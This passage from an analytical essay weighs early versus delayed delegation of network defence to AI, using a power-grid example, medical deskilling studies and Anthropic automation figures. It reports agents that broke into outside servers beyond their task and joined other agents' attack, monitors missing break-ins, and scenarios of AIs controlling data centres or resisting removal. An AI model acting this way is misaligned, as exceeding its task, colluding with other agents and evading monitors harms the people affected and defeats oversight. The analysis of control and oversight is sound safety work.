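In the grid example, suppose these measures cut the rogue risk of going without a defender from 15% to 8%. Going without would then be better than delegating at once, which carries a 10% risk. The risk after the test would fall from 5.6% to 3.9%, and waiting would be worthwhile if the window risk is below about 6.3%, up from 4.7%. The measures would probably also reduce the window risk, so advocates of waiting have a strong reason to pay for ordinary security.

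### Where these defences may fail

Many researchers doubt that this can last. After the July attack, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. An organisation can't repair a flaw that nobody knows about, and the agents in both the July attack and the Zero Energy test found new ways in. Agents can also search continuously. A defender has to get every setting right, and even the security specialists who designed Zero Energy made a mistake in its network, which the models used.

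Speed is another limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours is roughly the time between the end of one working day and the start of the next. The July agents needed less than 13 hours to spread across Hugging Face's servers. If attacks took only minutes, the recommending agent from the opening example would be too slow.

The evidence doesn't yet show that ordinary defences have reached this limit. OpenAI's staff had clear warnings in June and July and let the tests continue, so better judgement alone might have prevented the attack. Hugging Face removed the agents within days, with people in charge throughout. Nobody was responding on the Zero Energy network.

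The institute could test the limit by repeating the exercise with a human security team, a human team advised by AI, and an AI acting on its own. If the advised team stopped the attacks nearly as often as the AI acting on its own, the case for early delegation would be much weaker. If only the AI acting on its own kept up with the attacks, advocates of waiting would have to show that the window could stay short.

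People may also not adopt the defences in time. Generous and colleagues note that people are deeply reluctant to spend money on protection against threats that may never arrive. They also doubt that governments can keep powerful AI away from attackers, because safeguards are brittle and no country controls what others release. If waiting depends on every hospital and power company repairing flaws within hours, it may be no more realistic than relying on AI to be trustworthy.

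### The same models on both sides

The companies whose agents carried out the attacks also make the AI systems most likely to be used for defence. Since July, OpenAI has used its own models to search its research systems for flaws. In its report, OpenAI recommends wider use of AI for defence and expects criminals to copy what its agents did. The British government wants frontier AI to protect its networks, while its own institute shows how well such models can break into networks.

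A defender might fail in the same way as the attacker. In July many agents saw that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, and Cotra found them eager to help their "peers" even when they gained nothing. A defender built from the same model might do the same if it met such a group while guarding a network. As with auditors, choosing a defender from a different company would reduce this danger.

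OpenAI replies that the July agents ran without the safeguards it gives customers. In its preliminary experiments, its standard product instructions and software cut the tendency to break into outside systems to less than 1% of the original level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are encouraging for defenders with limited powers, but they come from OpenAI's own experiments. A defender that must act against a rogue AI may also need some of the freedom those safeguards remove.

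An incident can therefore raise both risks. Suppose that after an attack like July's, the government in the grid example raises its estimate of the rogue risk without a defender from 15% to 20%, and the chance that its own defender is misaligned from 20% to 30%. Delegating immediately now carries a 15% risk, and waiting for the test leaves a later risk of 9.2%. The highest window risk that justifies waiting rises from 4.7% to about 6.4%, even though rogue AI looks more dangerous. The government should still delegate immediately if the attack has also pushed its estimate of the window risk above that figure.

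## How hard delegation is to undo

A government that delegates in a hurry may later want its authority back. In the grid example, the alignment test became worthless once the operators could reverse about 55% of defections, so it matters whether they could. The defender might resist them or act faster than they do. Their staff might have lost the skills to do its work, or they might no longer have the people and money for it.

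### Switching off the defender

An off switch protects people only if someone learns in time that it is needed. OpenAI did not learn of its agents' July break-in until about a week after it ended.

Finding out what agents have done gets harder as their number grows. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any moment in August 2026. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions Anthropic analysed from that month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

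People could not do this checking themselves. At one second per decision, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need about 139 years to check a billion. Anthropic's chance of stopping a defection therefore depends mostly on whether its software detects it. The number of blocked actions is not a measure of how many dangerous ones the software let through, and monitors that read records afterwards would have missed one of the three break-ins that Anthropic tested them on.

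Removing a misaligned AI may not be enough if it has already helped to build its replacement. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes Anthropic's warning that in a world where AIs build their own successors, rare misalignment could keep "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control". If a grid operator replaced a suspect defender with the same developer's next version, the new one might be misaligned in the same way.

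Even an obedient defender is risky to switch off, because doing so reopens the vulnerability window. The government in the grid example would go back to a 15% risk from rogue AI. Operators who only half suspected that their defender was misaligned might reasonably leave it running, so a misaligned defender might never need to resist shutdown.

### Whether people forget how

The best measurements of skill loss come from medicine, where doctors examining the bowel use software that marks possible growths on their screen. A Polish study looked at 1,443 examinations that 19 doctors performed without the software. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before their clinics adopted the software, and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this drop as a warning sign rather than a demonstrated effect, because the study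 only compared results before and after adoption, and something else may have changed in that time.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

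| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start, once the analysis allowed for differences between patients.

The Polish doctors' odds of finding a growth fell by about 27%. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the plausible range ran from a 24% drop to a 12% rise, which is hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish one but consistent with a smaller one. The Norwegian trial also left out growths under 5 millimetres, which may be where a doctor's attention slips first. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The 13 doctors had done only about 134 examinations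 each with the software, so the trial doesn't show what happens after years of use.

These doctors also kept steering the instrument and studying the screen themselves, while the software only pointed things out. An analyst whose AI defender quarantines machines overnight gets no practice, so the Norwegian result is more reassuring for defenders that recommend actions than for defenders that take them. Anecdotes from programmers, who have handed more of their work to AI, are less reassuring. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes one employee who had written no code for about five months, and another who described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

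### When a lost skill doesn't come back

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models how a loss of skill could become permanent. Let z be an organisation's capacity to deal with unfamiliar problems, from 0 to 1, and let s be how much its people still explore problems for themselves, also from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, capacity changes at the rate

ηsz²(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z.

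The first term is the skill people gain by practising, and the second is the skill they lose by not practising, at rates set by η and ρ respectively. The first term contains z squared, so a team with little skill left gains almost nothing from an hour's practice. This is because it no longer has the mentors and routines that make practice useful.

In Battu's illustration, η is 4, ρ is 1, and exploration falls from 0.85 to 0.25 as AI use rises from nothing to its maximum. Capacity settles at about 0.95 without AI and at about 0.71 with AI use at half its maximum. When AI use is above about 58% of its maximum, capacity falls towards zero whatever its starting level. If the organisation then gives up AI completely, capacity recovers on its own as long as it is still above about 0.05. If the organisation cuts back only to half the maximum, capacity recovers only from above about 0.29.

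The decline in people's capacity can stay hidden for a long time, because people who have little left may still do familiar work well. A security team might handle every routine alarm and discover the loss only when attackers change their methods.

Battu also finds that private users adopt more AI than is best for society. Users get all of today's gains, but some of the value of a skilled person goes to others, for example through mentoring. In Battu's illustrative formulas, the best level of AI use for society is a little under half the maximum, but private users choose the maximum, which is well past the tipping point. A hospital that lets its security analysts go saves their salaries, but other hospitals that might have borrowed or hired them in an emergency bear part of the loss.

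Battu hasn't fitted the model to data, and the tipping point depends on the assumption that rebuilding a skill gets harder as less of it remains. If teams with the least skill relearned fastest, recovery would be smooth. The result also reverses when AI makes people explore more, for instance by asking an analyst for a diagnosis before showing its own. The Norwegian doctors' results may have stayed steady because the AI's design helped them, or because they used it too briefly to lose skill.

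### Budgets, staff and habits

An organisation may also become so dependent on an AI that removing it would mean rebuilding the organisation. AI companies have gone furthest in this direction. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. In August it "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. An AI leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

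All of these figures come from Anthropic. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company arrived at the 26% by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages, having Claude investigate how much AI had contributed to each, and having a separate Claude model grade the results. Outsiders can't easily check such numbers. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

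Even so, the figures give some idea of what removing AI would involve. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its best model than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. If it was four, Anthropic would need four times as many people to do the same work without AI. Some of the work would stop. In April Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of software errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

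Old habits would also be slow to return. One employee said colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, and each favour created a little debt and mutual awareness. They now ask Claude instead. If the company switched Claude off, its staff would have to relearn whom to ask.

Dependence can also show up as unwillingness to work without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that its new experiment on programmers' productivity had produced unreliable data, mainly because many more developers had declined to take part rather than work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also affected who took part. Developers who won't give up AI for a study might still do so in an emergency, so this is weaker evidence of dependence than a loss of skill.

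The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reports that Uber used up its AI budget in four months. A company that overspends on AI has good reason to cut back, but it can also cover the cost by hiring fewer people, which makes cutting back harder the following year.

### Drift

Drift is growth in reliance that no one decides on. Anthropic's figure went from under 1% to 26% in six months, and it could have risen that much simply because many employees each gave Claude slightly larger tasks every week. The same thing is happening elsewhere. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

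People who rely more on AI don't always pay less attention to it. *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), a short summary of a company study, reports that the length of time Claude Code worked on its own nearly doubled in three months. Experienced users gave it more freedom, but they also monitored it actively. It is unclear whether they would keep monitoring it after a few years without trouble.

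Gradual dependence on an AI defender can remove the option to wait before anyone uses it. Unlike a share option, this one has no stated expiry date. A hospital might lose the ability to run its network without an AI defender when the last analyst who knows how to do so retires, and nobody would note the date. Suppose the grid's operators can reverse 60% of defections when they install the defender, and growing dependence slowly cuts this to 20%. The share they can't reverse rises from 40% to 80%, so the delegation risk doubles from 4% to 8%, although nobody has made a new decision and the defender hasn't changed.

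The AI Futures Project expects most of the powerful people who run AI programmes to trust AIs too early and let them make decisions too late. It describes an awkward period in which AIs control their own data centres and improve themselves, and so could take over if they chose, while people still insist on approving decisions that the AIs would make better and faster. The group isn't confident about this, since it makes sense for people to keep making the decisions if the AIs are honest but want a different future than people do.

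A grid could end up in the same position if engineers gave the defender passwords to one system after another, each for a good practical reason, while the rules still required a person to approve every quarantine. The defender could then wreck the whole grid if it were misaligned, but waiting for approval would make it too slow to stop a fast attack. Drift makes this more likely, because a new password attracts less attention than a proposal to stop asking for approval.

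The reader who objected to Kokotajlo's vocabulary thought that unless people agree on what counts as a trust handoff, nobody can show that a forecast of one in a particular year was wrong. The reader also doubted that anyone would ever make a choice that felt like handing over trust. Kokotajlo agreed that handoffs would be easier to discuss if people could measure them, but didn't accept that the idea was untestable. The reader's second doubt also describes drift well, since dependence can grow without anyone deciding to hand over trust. That is a reason to measure dependence directly instead of waiting for a datable event.

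In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) compares gradual handoff to the way each generation takes over from the last without anyone choosing it, but still expects some distinct decisions along the way, such as whether to give AIs control over the legal system. A grid operator would face a similar decision when its AI defender needed authority to act without approval, but by then the operator might have no staff left who could work without it.

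Measurement could make drift visible earlier. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking measures such as the share of AI research spending that goes to capital rather than people, and whether human oversight keeps up as research speeds up. Anthropic says it will keep publishing its own measurements, and Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. A hospital could start by measuring how many hours it could defend its network without the AI.

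### Handing authority back

Some people expect authority to be easier to recover than this suggests. The writer who suggested that AIs might hand decisions back thinks a handback is likely enough that people shouldn't dismantle their own decision-making institutions in the meantime. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a legal process, similar to a constitutional convention, through which humans could retake control, and wants developers to train AIs to worry about permanently locking in any set of values.

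Bentham's Bulldog also questions whether leaving power with humans is the more reversible choice. Humans have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods, so a world that people run and might later hand to AIs isn't obviously safer than one that AIs run and might later hand back. This is a fair objection to treating human control as free of risk. One difference, though, is that people may lose their abilities while an AI is in charge, which doesn't happen to an AI under human control.

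A commenter on the idea of AIs handing decisions back argued that, after a handoff, people would mostly advise the AIs, answer their questions and review their proposals. Reviewing a plan exercises judgement about someone else's solution, but not the ability to think of the options, put the steps in order, choose under pressure and see the choice through. People judge difficult work well because they have done similar work themselves, so reviewers rely on experience they are no longer gaining. The most demanding decisions, which build judgement, also tend to go to the AIs first.

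The commenter thought the loss of human skill would go unnoticed, since reviewers can keep writing competent-sounding reviews long after they have lost the ability to do the work themselves. The loss would also be worse if the AIs did well, because nothing would expose it and keeping spare human skill would look wasteful.

Medical studies suggest that reviewing is hard even for people who still have the skill. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic problems and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors who had access to it failed to use much of its help. In other studies, readers of medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and training in how AI works didn't stop doctors from following bad advice.

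None of this tests whether people lose the ability to do the work after years of only reviewing it. Anthropic may provide a test, since it expects that once Claude's code is as good as its staff's, they will stop writing code and only review it. The company could ask a random group of engineers to write some code unaided every month and compare them a year later with those who only reviewed.

A legal right to retake control would help most with a defender that was aligned but made poor decisions, because it would obey the order. A misaligned defender might ignore the law, and people would then need physical control of its computers and enough skill to take over its work.

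### Keeping a way back

Drills are the most direct way to find out whether people can still manage without the AI. A hospital could run its network defence without the AI for one shift a month, or rehearse on a copy of the network so that a real attacker couldn't exploit the gap. The last phase of the Norwegian trial worked like a long drill and showed that those doctors had kept their skill, while the Polish study appeared to find a decline. So drills can reveal a loss, although neither study tested whether regular practice prevents one. Sánchez recommends measuring doctors' performance with and without AI. Battu's model implies that drills should also include unfamiliar problems, because routine ones may hide the loss.

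Keeping spare human capacity means employing more people than are needed once the AI is in use, and giving them real work. Battu suggests protected time for practice, apprenticeships, and having people diagnose the most serious cases before they see the AI's answer. If rebuilding gets harder as skill disappears, a small expert team that keeps training newcomers is worth far more than a plan to hire one later. But such a team is easy to cut in a quiet year, and nobody has shown how large it has to be.

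If staff had to pass a recent drill before an expiring grant of authority could be renewed, owners would find it harder to renew out of habit. The owners could still drop the rule when it became inconvenient, as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. They would find it harder to overrule a regulator or insurer that controlled renewal.

The best practical evidence is for keeping suppliers replaceable. Hugging Face's staff could switch models while analysing the July attack because they held the logs themselves and the new model could read them. Shared formats for logs and permissions would make such a switch easier, which in Battu's terms lowers the barrier between one routine and another. Having a second supplier means an organisation doesn't have to depend on one company's AI, though it would still depend on AI.

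The off switch should sit outside the systems that the defender manages, because an operator who needs the defender's permission to revoke its credentials can't count on being able to revoke them. Someone should also test the switch, since an untested one may disconnect the wrong machines.

All of these measures are easiest to take before the defender goes into service. The Norwegian researchers measured the doctors' skill before the doctors saw the software, and without that measurement they could not have known that the skill had survived. A grid operator that installs its defender before measuring its staff's skill will have no baseline for later comparison.
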